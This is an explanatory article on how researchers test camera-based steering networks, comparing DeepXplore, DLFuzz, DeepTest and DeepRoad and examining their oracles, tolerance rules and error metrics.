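# Metamorphic and coverage-guided testing of neural steering models

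## Steering networks and the problem of knowing when they are wrong

A steering network is a neural network that turns one or more camera images into a steering angle. Engineers train it on video of human driving until its angles come close to the driver's, rather than programming it with rules about lanes or kerbs. Since 2017, software-testing researchers have built tools that search for faults in such networks. A typical tool takes a seed image, which is a recorded or simulated view of a road, and alters it by adding rain or fog, changing the light or generating new scenery. The tool reports a fault if the network's angle changes even though the road has not. DeepXplore (Pei and colleagues, 2017) was the earliest of the well-known tools. DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) followed, using image filters to add weather and camera effects, and DeepRoad (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,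 2018) used a generative network to add snow and rain.

None of these tools has a list of correct steering angles to check against, so each needs some other rule for identifying wrong ones. The way the networks learn to steer helps explain why no such list exists.

### Learning to steer by imitation

The idea of a network that learns to steer by watching a driver goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, which was tiny by present standards but could steer a vehicle on public roads. A later project, DAVE, drove a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. Its successor, DAVE-2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, appears in testing papers more often than any other design. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the company's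 later account, lists the questions behind the work, including whether human steering commands paired with video of the road contain enough information to learn from.

The NVIDIA team put three cameras behind the windshield of a car and recorded their video along with the driver's steering angle. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, mostly from New Jersey, by day and by night, in clear weather and in rain, fog and snow. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight means an infinite radius, so 1/r is zero. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 to the right and −0.02 to the left. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in one lane and sampled the video at ten frames per second. They also gave curves a larger share than they have on real roads, because a network trained mostly on straight road becomes biased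 towards driving straight.

A careful driver gives the network almost no examples of how to steer when the car is out of position. The left and right cameras helped supply them, since each records roughly what the centre camera would record if the car had moved sideways. The team paired those images with a command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds, and made further shifts and rotations by warping the images. Each shifted image therefore had a new label, so a tester who shifts an image may be wrong to expect the old angle to hold.

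The network has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values and is not trained. Five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers follow, and the last outputs a single number, the proposed 1/r. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

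A convolutional layer slides the same small grid of weights across the whole image to produce a map of responses, so a lane edge can trigger a response wherever it lies. DAVE-2 uses 5 × 5 grids in its first three convolutional layers and 3 × 3 grids in the other two. Because each layer reuses its grids across the image, about 250,000 weights are enough for some 27 million connections. Tian and colleagues average each response map to get one activation per neuron, which they need to calculate neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold.

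Training starts from an image and a known human command. The network outputs a command, the software measures how far it is from the human's, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient of that error with respect to the weights. A gradient lists, for each quantity that a number depends on, how much the number would change if that quantity changed slightly. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over the whole collection of frames.

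The weights stay fixed after training, but anyone with a copy of the network can still compute the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the input pixels. This gradient shows how changing each pixel would shift the angle left or right, and some testing tools use it to create altered images.

Nobody at NVIDIA labelled lane markings or road edges for the network, which learned from steering commands alone. When Bojarski and colleagues looked at how its first two convolutional layers responded to a picture of an unpaved road, they could make out the road's outline. For a picture of a forest with no road, they found mostly noise. The network had therefore learned useful road features without labels for them. Training it this way also means that it has no separate lane-finding component for an engineer to test, and Bojarski and colleagues end the paper by calling for methods to verify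 robustness.

### The Udacity challenge

Most of the early testing papers used entries to a public contest rather than NVIDIA's own network. The contest was the second self-driving-car challenge run by Udacity, an online education company, and it asked teams to predict the human driver's steering angle from images. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, report that the dataset has 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames (Zhang and colleagues count 5,614). The training frames come from five videos that together run for only about 28 minutes (1,694 seconds), which works out to about 20 frames per second from each of three cameras.

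The five videos show direct sunlight, hard shadows, tight turns, a summit and a fair amount of motorway traffic. Du and colleagues mention no rain, fog or snow when describing them, and suggest generating winter scenes artificially to fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues likewise list both Udacity recordings they used as sunny. A test with synthetic snow therefore probably exposes these networks to conditions their training never covered, whereas DAVE-2's own training data did include snow.

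Sources also disagree about what the steering labels measure and in which units. Tian and colleagues describe the label as the angle between the car's heading and its front wheels, up to 25 degrees either way, divided by 25 to give a value between −1 and 1. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) describes the labels as steering-wheel angles. It also uses 404,916 training frames, so "the Udacity dataset" does not always mean the same recordings. dolaameng's *udacity-SDC-baseline*, a personal repository of scripts for the same data, gives the angles in radians. A steering wheel turns many degrees for each degree the road wheels turn, so the meaning of any figure in degrees from these papers depends on which description is right.

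Five of the contest's networks recur in the testing literature:

- **Rambo**, which came second, merges the outputs of three convolutional networks (CNNs) in a final layer. Its input is the difference between consecutive frames, so it responds to what has moved. Two of the three networks follow NVIDIA's design and the third follows a steering model from comma.ai.
- **Chauffeur**, in third place, uses a CNN to extract features from each image and passes the features of the previous 100 images to an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that carries information from one frame to the next.
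- **Epoch**, in sixth place, is a single CNN that works on one image at a time.
- **Autumn** computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture between frames, and gives the result to a CNN.
- **Rwightman** is available as a trained network, but its team did not publish the details of its design.

The winner, Komanda, is missing from DeepTest and DeepRoad. Tian and colleagues picked Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch because all three used Keras, the only software framework their tool supported. Zhang and colleagues picked theirs because trained versions were public. These are reasonable grounds, but they make the five models a convenience sample of contest entries. No trained version of Epoch was available, so Tian and colleagues tested a reconstruction that they trained from its team's instructions.

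Rambo's third network comes from comma.ai, a company that builds driving software and released data and code in 2016. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, describe 7.25 hours of driving in 11 videos, filmed at 20 frames per second through the windshield of an Acura, with logs of speed, steering angle, position and other sensor readings. Their paper is about a network that generates road video; the steering model came with the code instead. In the repository's notes, Biasini, Hotz and colleagues present a steering-angle predictor as one of two example experiments and say the driving is mostly on highways. The data's licence forbids commercial use.

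### What an error score means

DAVE-2's designers trained it to minimise the mean squared error, or MSE. With $y_i$ for the human angle on frame $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's angle and $n$ for the number of frames,

$$MSE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

If a driver steered 0, 2, −4 and 10 degrees on four frames and a network predicts 1, 1, −1 and 15, the errors are 1, −1, 3 and 5 degrees. Their squares are 1, 1, 9 and 25, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 36/4 = 9 square degrees. The last frame contributes 25 of the 36. Taking the square root converts the result back to degrees and gives a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 3 degrees. On a scale where 25 degrees equals 1, the same predictions have an RMSE of 0.12 and an MSE of only 0.0144.

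The difference between MSE and RMSE matters because the testing literature has mixed them up. Tian and colleagues list a "reported MSE" of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.06 for Rambo and 0.08 for Epoch. But Du and colleagues state that Udacity scored the challenge by RMSE, and *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) gives Rambo's final leaderboard score as an RMSE of 0.056, which rounds to the same 0.06.

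The leaderboard figures are RMSEs, and the values that Tian and colleagues measured (0.06, 0.05 and 0.10) look like RMSEs too. Du and colleagues calculated that a program which always answers "straight ahead" has an RMSE of 0.2076 on the test frames, and so an MSE of about 0.043. If Rambo's 0.06 were an MSE, the contest's runner-up would have steered worse than that program. Du and colleagues also compared their own best network, which had an RMSE of 0.0709, with the final leaderboard and placed it fourth. That fits the leaderboard figures, since Chauffeur came third with 0.06 and Epoch came sixth with 0.08.

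Chauffeur's true MSE is then about 0.0036, roughly one-seventeenth of the listed 0.06. Its typical error is about 1.5 degrees if the scale runs to 25 degrees, or 3.4 degrees of steering-wheel angle if the labels are in radians. The slip affects testing because DeepTest sets its tolerance for altered images as a multiple of the MSE on the original ones. With a multiple of one and the 25-degree scale, a tester who used 0.06 as the MSE would report only errors above 6.1 degrees, rather than those above 1.5.

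### Scoring stored images and letting the network drive

All of these scores come from offline testing, in which the tester compares predicted angles on a fixed set of images, so a bad angle on one frame has no effect on the next. In closed-loop testing, the network drives a car in a simulator or on a track, and each output affects the next image.

NVIDIA's team tested DAVE-2 in closed-loop simulation before taking it onto the road. Their simulator replayed video from a human-driven car and warped each frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention, which the team assumed would take six seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore take up 60 seconds and give an "autonomy" of 90 per cent. On real roads, excluding lane changes and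 turns from one road to another, the car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a typical drive near the team's office, and it covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without anyone taking over.

Offline scores are a poor guide to driving performance. A small error that always points the same way barely affects an average over stored frames, but it adds up on the road. The NVIDIA team needed recovery images for this reason, and warned that without them the car slowly drifts off the road. A large error on one frame may do no harm if the next few angles correct it. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared offline prediction error directly with driving quality and found that the two do not necessarily correlate. The original DeepTest and DeepRoad experiments were offline, so they counted wrong steering angles rather than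 crashes.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. An oracle for a program that sorts names only has to check that the output contains the same names in alphabetical order. Nobody has such a rule for a steering network. Tian and colleagues argue that writing a specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, which is the work that training on recordings was meant to avoid.

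Each recorded frame comes with the steering angle the driver chose, but that angle is only one of several acceptable answers, since a car can safely tolerate small variations. It is not always a good answer either, because human drivers wander within their lane. The NVIDIA team had to mark the lane centre by hand for each frame of its simulator videos. If a frame is altered to add fog, it has no recorded angle, because no one drove down that road in those conditions. Having people label thousands of synthetic images would remove most of the reason for generating them automatically.

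When the correct answer is unknown, testers can use comparisons instead, in two ways. One is differential testing, the method behind DeepXplore, in which the tester gives the same image to several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this method cannot test one network in isolation. It also misses any mistake that the networks share, which is a worry for contest entries that learned from the same half hour of video and in part copied the same NVIDIA design.

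The other way is to compare a single network's outputs on the seed image and on the altered one. The tester states in advance how the two steering angles should relate (a metamorphic relation), usually that they should be nearly equal. DeepTest and DeepRoad work like this. Agreement between the runs shows only that the network is consistent. A network that steers into the verge in both sunshine and rain passes the test. A disagreement indicates an error only if the alteration did not change the correct angle.

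## DeepXplore: finding images on which similar networks disagree

Differential testing began with ordinary software. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, call it a pseudo-oracle. In its usual form, they write, a tester compares the outputs of several programs written independently to the same specification. Testers have used it on C compilers, Java virtual machines and PDF viewers.

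*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to neural networks and added a search. It starts from an image on which the networks agree and changes it until they disagree, so it can find disagreements that comparing the networks on recorded images would miss. It uses gradients to decide how to change the image, which requires the weights of every network under test.

### The search step by step

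Pei and colleagues describe how the search works on classifiers, which are networks that sort images into classes and give each class a confidence between 0 and 1.

1. Take a seed image that all the networks put in the same class, *c*. Nobody has to label it.
2. Pick one of the networks at random.
3. Build a score that rises when the other networks become more confident in *c* and falls when the chosen network does.
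4. Add to the score the output of one neuron that no test has activated so far.
5. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and adjust it so that the new image will respect whatever limits the tester has set.
6. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add the result to the image.
7. Run all the networks on the new image. If the chosen network now disagrees with the rest, save the image and go on to the next seed. If not, return to step 3.

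The run ends when neuron coverage reaches a target.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the joint objective. Let $F_k(x)[c]$ be the confidence of network $k$ that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, let $j$ be the chosen network and let $f_n(x)$ be the output of the inactive neuron. The search tries to maximise

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how hard the search pushes the chosen network away from the old answer, relative to keeping the other networks on it, and $\lambda_2$ sets how much activating the neuron counts in the search. For the driving tests, Pei and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

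Suppose the two other networks have confidences of 0.90 and 0.80 in the old class *c*, the chosen network has 0.85, and the neuron's output is 0.2. The objective is then 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.87. If a step reduces the first two confidences only slightly, to 0.88 and 0.79, but cuts the chosen network's to 0.45 and raises the neuron's output to 0.5, the objective rises to 1.27. After a few more such steps, another class will overtake *c* in the chosen network.

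A search for disagreement alone might return many versions of the same underlying fault, so Pei and colleagues included the neuron term, expecting that activating new neurons would lead the search to different faults.

### From classes to steering angles

A steering network has no classes and no confidences, only a single number as output. The objective therefore needs translating, and Pei and colleagues do not set out a translation. The most direct one puts the angle where the confidence was. With $\theta_k(x)$ for the angle from network $k$, counted as positive to the right, the first two terms become

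$$\sum_{k\neq j}\theta_k(x)\;-\;\lambda_1\theta_j(x)$$

Maximising this pushes the chosen network to the left and the others to the right, which separates them. The original objective kept the other networks at their old answer by raising their confidence in it, which can't exceed 1. An angle can keep growing, so this version moves the other networks away from their old answers too. To hold them still, a tester would have to penalise any movement away from their original angles.

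The stopping rule raises a similar problem because two steering angles, unlike two classes, almost always differ slightly, so someone has to choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues do not state their threshold. Their text and pictures present the disagreements as one car turning left where another turns right. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, a study of deliberate attacks on steering networks, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues use an explicit threshold to sort angles into directions.

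Steering direction alone would be a poor test of whether two networks disagree. On a nearly straight road, half a degree to the left and half a degree to the right are both good steering, even though the directions are opposite. Three degrees and twenty degrees to the right are the same direction, but on most bends at least one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements a tool reports depends heavily on how its designers define a disagreement, so the counts from the driving experiment are hard to interpret without that definition.

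### What the search may change

If the search could alter every pixel freely it might produce coloured static, so Pei and colleagues restricted it to three kinds of change.

The first imitates a change in lighting. Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, and nothing else in the picture changes.

The second covers part of the view with a single rectangle, as if something had blocked the lens by accident or on purpose. The search can put the rectangle anywhere and changes each pixel inside it according to that pixel's own gradient, so the patch can be patterned rather than plain.

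The third imitates dirt on the lens with many tiny dark squares. At each step the search selects a small square of the image and averages the gradient over it. If the average is positive, meaning that brightening the square would raise the objective, the search leaves the square unchanged. Squares can therefore only get darker, and the dark squares accumulate over successive steps.

Rain and snow are missing from this list because the gradients needed to imitate them are difficult to compute, as the team's later *DeepXplore* article in *Communications of the ACM* explains. The search can only use changes whose effect on the pixels it can differentiate.

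The lighting change is much simpler than the machinery around it suggests. If $b$ is the total amount added to each pixel, every image the search can reach has the form

$$x' = x + b\cdot\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for an image with the value 1 at every pixel. (Pixels that would go below 0 or above 255 stop at the limit.) However many thousand pixels the image has, the only unknown is $b$. The gradient $G$ has one entry per pixel value, $N$ in all, but a small change in $b$ changes the objective by roughly

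$$b\sum_{p}G_p = b\,N\,\text{mean}(G)$$

so the only thing the search takes from the gradient is whether its mean is positive or negative. If it is positive, the image gets brighter by one step, and if it is negative, darker by one step. The neuron term has no other influence here either. It can tip the choice between brighter and darker, but it can't lead the search to a different kind of picture.

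This problem is small enough that a tester could try every brightness change. With whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, a seed image has at most 510 altered versions, 255 darker and 255 brighter. Trying them all on 2,000 seeds takes about a million runs of each network, with no gradients and no access to the weights. It would also show the range of brightness over which the networks agree, which is more useful than one image on which they disagree. A gradient search can miss a disagreement that lies beyond a dip in the objective, and the *Communications of the ACM* article acknowledges that finding no errors doesn't guarantee that there are none. The same article mentions later work in which Pei and colleagues enumerated every possible outcome for transformations that have few enough of them.

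### The driving experiment

Pei and colleagues tested three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network, which they trained on the Udacity data. DAVE-orig copies the published design. DAVE-norminit drops the first batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through the network, and starts training from normalised random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and adds dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them.

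For each network they drew 2,000 seed images at random from the test set and counted the inputs that produced a difference.

| Network | Neurons | Reported accuracy (1 − MSE) | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 99.91% | 1,720 |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 99.94% | 1,866 |
| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 99.96% | 1,930 |

If each seed yields at most one difference, the search succeeded on 86 to 97 per cent of seeds. These counts come from the lighting change alone, although Pei and colleagues show sample pictures for all three kinds of change. Each count is the number of seeds for which some change in brightness made the networks disagree.

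DeepXplore reports these counts without the size of that change. A slightly darker road is a fair test of a steering network, but a nearly black image no longer shows a road, so nobody could say how a car should steer from it. It is therefore unknown how many of the 1,720 to 1,930 images are valid inputs.

By the measure in the accuracy column, Du and colleagues' program that always steers straight ahead would be about 95.7 per cent accurate. The three networks are clearly better, but their scores look too good. They correspond to RMSEs of 0.02 to 0.03, roughly half of Rambo's 0.056, so Pei and colleagues may have measured them on different frames or on a different scale.

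On a laptop, the search took about half a second to find the first image on which the driving networks disagreed. Oddly, the step size barely affected the time, which was 0.51 seconds with a step of 0.01 and 0.54 seconds with a step of 100. A search that had to change the brightness substantially should have needed far more of the small steps. Either fixed overhead accounts for most of the half second, or the networks were already so close to disagreeing on a seed image that hardly any change was necessary.

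The best-known result is a pair of pictures of a bend with a guardrail. On the original, a DAVE-2 network correctly steers left. On a slightly darker copy it steers right, and Pei and colleagues write that it "crashes into the guardrail". The test was offline, so the crash is inferred from a single steering angle. The pair is still good evidence of a fault, because slightly dimmer light doesn't change the direction of the bend.

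### What a disagreement proves

If one network steers hard left and another hard right on the same image of a bend, they can't both be correct. But the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, and both may be. With three networks, a tester can take a majority vote. Pei and colleagues do this to label images for retraining, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. R&D World, a trade magazine, illustrates the same reasoning with a darkened photo on which one network steers left and two steer right, so the tool treats the first as probably wrong.

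The vote is weaker evidence against the dissenting network than it looks, because DeepXplore picks that network at random and then searches for an image that makes it disagree with the rest. A different pick would have produced a different dissenter. Comparison with the seed image gives stronger evidence, and it works with one network as well as with three. If the networks' shared answer on the seed image was right, and darkening the image doesn't change the right answer, then any network that departs from that answer is wrong.

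Disagreement can also be harmless, since two competent drivers will take the same bend at slightly different angles. Two compilers that follow the same language standard, by contrast, should usually produce programs that behave identically. A 2017 blog post, also called *DeepXplore*, points out that people who build ensembles, which combine several networks' outputs, treat disagreement among the members as normal, whereas the tool treats the network that disagrees with the rest as faulty. Rambo is such an ensemble.

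A more serious gap is that the method misses errors that all the networks share. *Paper Summary* (2017), another blog post on the tool, compares it to N-version programming, in which independent teams write the same program so that their mistakes will differ. The post observes that DeepXplore relies on most of the networks not having the same bug. Pei and colleagues accept the limitation but consider it minor in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently and are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

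This defence does not fit DeepXplore's own driving test, in which all three networks were based on the same design and trained on the same data. Suppose each network steers wrongly on 10 per cent of darkened images. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1 per cent of the images. But if the mistakes come from a lack of dark roads in the training data, they may fall largely on the same images. If they all did, the test would find none of them.

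Pei and colleagues also measured how different two networks must be for the search to work, using small networks that read handwritten digits. They trained a standard network on 60,000 images, made altered copies of it and averaged the number of steps to the first disagreement over 100 seeds. When the copies differed by one training image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It took 616 steps when they differed by 100 training images and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Changing the design had a larger effect. With one extra filter per convolutional layer, the search took 70 steps, and with four it took 19.

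DeepXplore reasonably presents this as a sign of how sensitive the search is, but the number of differences also reflects how unlike the networks are as much as how often they are wrong. Two identical networks would produce no differences even if both steered off the road. The driving results fit this reading. DAVE-dropout, whose design departs furthest from the other two, had the most differences and the lowest error on ordinary images, while DAVE-orig had the fewest differences and the highest error. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that the count can't be used to score how well a network steers.

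### DLFuzz and testing without a second network

DeepXplore needs several networks, but a company may have only one. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement by comparing a single network's output before and after a change to the image. It borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many mutated inputs and keeping the promising ones for further mutation.

The objective resembles DeepXplore's, with rival classes in place of rival networks:

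$$\sum_{i}c_i - c + \lambda\sum_{i}n_i$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the next most likely classes (four by default), and the $n_i$ are the outputs of the neurons selected for activation (ten by default). Altered images that raise neuron coverage and stay very close to the original go back into the pool for further changes.

DLFuzz uses that closeness to detect errors, where DeepXplore used other networks. If nobody can see the difference between two pictures, the correct answer must be the same for both, so a network that changes its answer is wrong about at least one of them. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 images that had changed the networks' answers and found none whose subject had changed. On the same six image classifiers Pei and colleagues used, DLFuzz produced on average over four times as many error-inducing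 images as DeepXplore, with changes about 90 per cent smaller. It was usually faster, although on the largest network it took 59 per cent longer per image. The comparison used only 20 starting images per network.

However, this approach finds a narrower range of faults. The invisible changes are adversarial perturbations, small adjustments computed to fool a particular network. A camera is unlikely to record them by chance, whereas darker roads and dirty lenses will occur in ordinary driving. Guo and colleagues also tested only classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday objects, where any change of class counts as an error. To apply the same comparison to a steering network, testers must decide how many degrees the angle may move before the change counts as a fault.

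## Metamorphic relations as a test of the steering angle

The idea of comparing one program's answers on two related inputs is much older than DLFuzz. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) noted that testers usually ignore inputs that don't reveal an error, and proposed building new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map of two-way roads. On a large map, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But the shortest route from B to A must be as long as the one from A to B, so if the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

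Later papers tend to explain the idea with the sine function. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees. Few people could tell whether that is right, but adding 360 degrees to an angle doesn't change its sine, so the program must return the same number for 388 degrees. If it doesn't, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the true value.

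Zhang and colleagues write the general form as

$$p(f_I(x))=f_O(p(x))$$

where $p$ is a correct program, $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ is the change that should follow in the output. Adding 360 degrees should leave the sine as it was. Reversing the sign of the angle should reverse the sign of the sine. A metamorphic relation can therefore predict a particular change as well as no change, although the early steering tests used only relations of the "no change" kind.

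### DeepTest's tolerance

Tian and colleagues argue that a steering angle should not change significantly when the light or weather changes, or when the image is blurred or slightly shifted or tilted. If a network steers 4 degrees to the right on a dry road, it should steer about 4 degrees to the right on a rainy copy of the same image. Requiring exactly equal angles would flag almost every image as a violation, so they needed a tolerance loose enough to ignore harmless differences but tight enough to catch real faults.

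They based the tolerance on the network's ordinary errors. Let $y_i$ be the driver's angle on seed image $i$, let $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ be the network's angle on the altered copy, and let $MSE_{orig}$ be the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The relation is then

$$(y_i-\hat{y}_i^{\,t})^2\le\lambda\,MSE_{orig}$$

and the tester chooses $\lambda$. For Chauffeur, DeepTest lists an MSE of 0.06. With $\lambda$ = 5 the right-hand side is 0.30, whose square root is 0.548. On a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, that is 13.7 degrees, more than half of the steering range on either side.

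The listed 0.06 may be an RMSE rather than an MSE. The contest's leaderboard suggests this, and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) also gives Chauffeur's published score as an RMSE. In that case, the tolerance was 3.4 degrees if the DeepTest software computed the MSE by the formula, and only the table's label is wrong, but it was 13.7 degrees if someone typed in the listed value.

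On either reading, a less accurate network gets a wider tolerance. By the first calculation, Epoch's listed error of 0.10 allows 17.7 degrees and Rambo's 0.05 allows 12.5. The same bad angle could count as a violation for Rambo but not for Epoch, so it is risky to rank the networks by their violations.

DeepTest's formula compares the network's angle on the altered image with the driver's angle on the seed image. The network's own angle on the seed image enters only through the average error. The rule is therefore in effect an accuracy test, and a frame on which the network already steers badly in sunshine can count as a violation in rain. If a network's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 2.5 per cent of *unaltered* frames would break the rule at $\lambda$ = 5, and about 32 per cent at $\lambda$ = 1.

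### DeepRoad's rule without labels

DeepRoad leaves the driver out. Zhang and colleagues count a violation when the network's own two angles differ by more than a fixed bound $\delta$:

$$|\hat{y}_i-\hat{y}_i^{\,t}|>\delta$$

This works on any road video, even one without a steering record. The same image can pass one rule and fail the other. Suppose the driver steered 10 degrees to the right and both tools allow a difference of 5 degrees.

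| Network on seed image | Network on altered image | DeepTest's rule | DeepRoad's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 17° | Violation (7° from driver) | Violation (8° change) |
| 2° | 2° | Violation (8° from driver) | No violation |
| 6° | 14° | No violation (4° from driver) | Violation (8° change) |

In the second row, the weather had no effect, so DeepTest's rule has picked up an ordinary prediction error. In the third row, the weather changed the angle by 8 degrees, but the network went from steering too little to steering too much and stayed within 5 degrees of the driver's angle both times. DeepRoad's rule is the better test of whether rain disturbs a network, while DeepTest's is closer to a test of whether the network steers acceptably in rain.

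The size of $\delta$ is as arbitrary as that of $\lambda$. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report that DeepRoad's bounds start at 10 degrees of steering-wheel angle. They convert this to 1.39 degrees at the road wheels by scaling a 180-degree range to a 25-degree one. The steering ratio of 14.4 to 1 that they use for their own labels would instead give 0.69 degrees.

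### A filter that can hide failures

Some alterations change the correct angle, and Tian and colleagues added a second condition to exclude them. For each type of alteration and each setting, such as a rotation of 3 degrees, they computed the network's MSE on all the images altered that way. They counted violations only if

$$|MSE_{altered}-MSE_{orig}|\le\varepsilon$$

For example, nobody can state the right steering for an image rotated by 30 degrees without looking at its content. The network's average error rises sharply on such images, and the filter removes them.

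This filter is flawed because it uses the tested network's own error to determine whether a test is fair. If brightening the images by some amount makes a network steer wrongly on most roads, its average error will rise and the filter will drop that setting, so none of those failures will be counted. The only failures left will be those too rare to raise the average much.

DeepTest did not apply the filter to rain, to fog or to its guided search, which stacks several alterations to activate more neurons. It exempted rain and fog because they should not change the correct angle. That is sensible, but the counts for weather and for simple alterations were therefore produced under different rules. For instance, Epoch's listed error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 in fog. If those are MSEs, the gap of 0.08 would have excluded fog at the main setting of $\varepsilon$ = 0.03. If they are RMSEs, the gap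 between the squares is 0.022 and fog would have passed.

### What 6,339 violations amount to

Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 violations across Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo at $\lambda$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.03. The total depends heavily on $\lambda$.

| λ | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
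| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

(The paper's text swaps two of these figures, giving rain 4,448 and fog 741. Its counts for the separate networks add up to the values shown here.)

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 makes the tolerated angle about 3.2 times as wide. Violations from simple alterations such as blurring and brightening then almost disappear, so nearly all of them were small departures from the driver's angle. Nearly a third of the fog violations remain, which suggests much larger errors.

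Most of the fog violations come from Rambo, which had 4,112 in fog, or 65 per cent of the 6,339 violations. Chauffeur had 201 violations in fog and 650 in rain, where Rambo had 27. These differences are too large for the uneven tolerances to explain. They are probably the most useful result in the table, because an engineer can use them to decide which network to examine in which weather.

As further evidence that the violations are real faults, Tian and colleagues report an MSE of 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on the corresponding seed images. But they had selected the violating images for their large errors, so a large gap was bound to appear.

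Their manual check is more informative. They reviewed the reported violations and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be false positives, meaning that the network's angle was safe. Ninety of the 130 came from Rambo. They call the check subjective and approximate. The tool's own designers made the judgements, using still images.

Even if every remaining violation is a genuine error, DeepTest has found fewer than 6,000 separate faults. Its table of "unique erroneous behaviors" counts images, and one fault can cause errors on many images. The 1998 report on metamorphic testing includes a search program that skips a list entry because it has "+2" where "+1" belongs. This one fault makes many searches fail, and correcting one character repairs them all. Similarly, one weakness, such as a reliance on contrast at the road's edge, could explain the violations on all 4,112 of Rambo's foggy images. The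 images come from video in which neighbouring frames are a fraction of a second apart and almost identical, and they all have the same fog effect.

In conventional code, a tester can trace a violation to its cause. The programme of MET 2021 (2021), a workshop on metamorphic testing, describes researchers who found a bug in a lane-keeping system this way. They reported it to the team behind the engineering software MATLAB, who confirmed the bug and corrected the code. A steering network has no faulty line of code to correct, so a tester can't group violations by the line that caused them. A count of the images that produce violations therefore mostly measures how many similar images the tester tried.

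### When the expected angle is wrong

A violation of a metamorphic relation is evidence of a fault only if the relation is correct, and the steering angle often should change when the view is shifted or rotated. For DAVE-2's training data, Bojarski and colleagues labeled each shifted view with a new steering command that would bring the car back into position. A network that learned to make this correction would change its angle on a shifted image, and DeepTest's rule could count the change as a fault.

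The way the tester shifts the image also matters. When a car moves sideways, the road just in front of it slides a long way across the picture while distant hills hardly move. To imitate this, the NVIDIA team assumed a flat world, in which, as *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* explains, a pixel's height in the image gives its distance from the camera. DeepTest slides the whole picture by the same number of pixels, which looks more like the view from a camera that has turned slightly. If the whole car has turned, it needs to steer back, but if someone has knocked the camera on its mount, the original angle is still right. Both cases produce the same picture, so a rule based only on the picture can't determine which angle to expect.

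A better relation for a sideways move would predict that the car steers further to the right when it is further to the left. The problem is small in DeepTest's results. Translation, rotation, scaling and shear together produced 102 of the 6,339 violations, but the guided search may also have included some of these changes.

Zhang and colleagues assume that weather leaves the steering angle roughly unchanged. This is reasonable while the tyres grip, because the angle for a bend then depends mainly on the bend's shape. On snow the tyres slip more, so the same angle turns the car less, and a careful driver slows down and steers gently. A network that outputs only an angle cannot slow the car. The dry-road angle is a fair expectation if the car is already going slowly, but a poor one at motorway speed.

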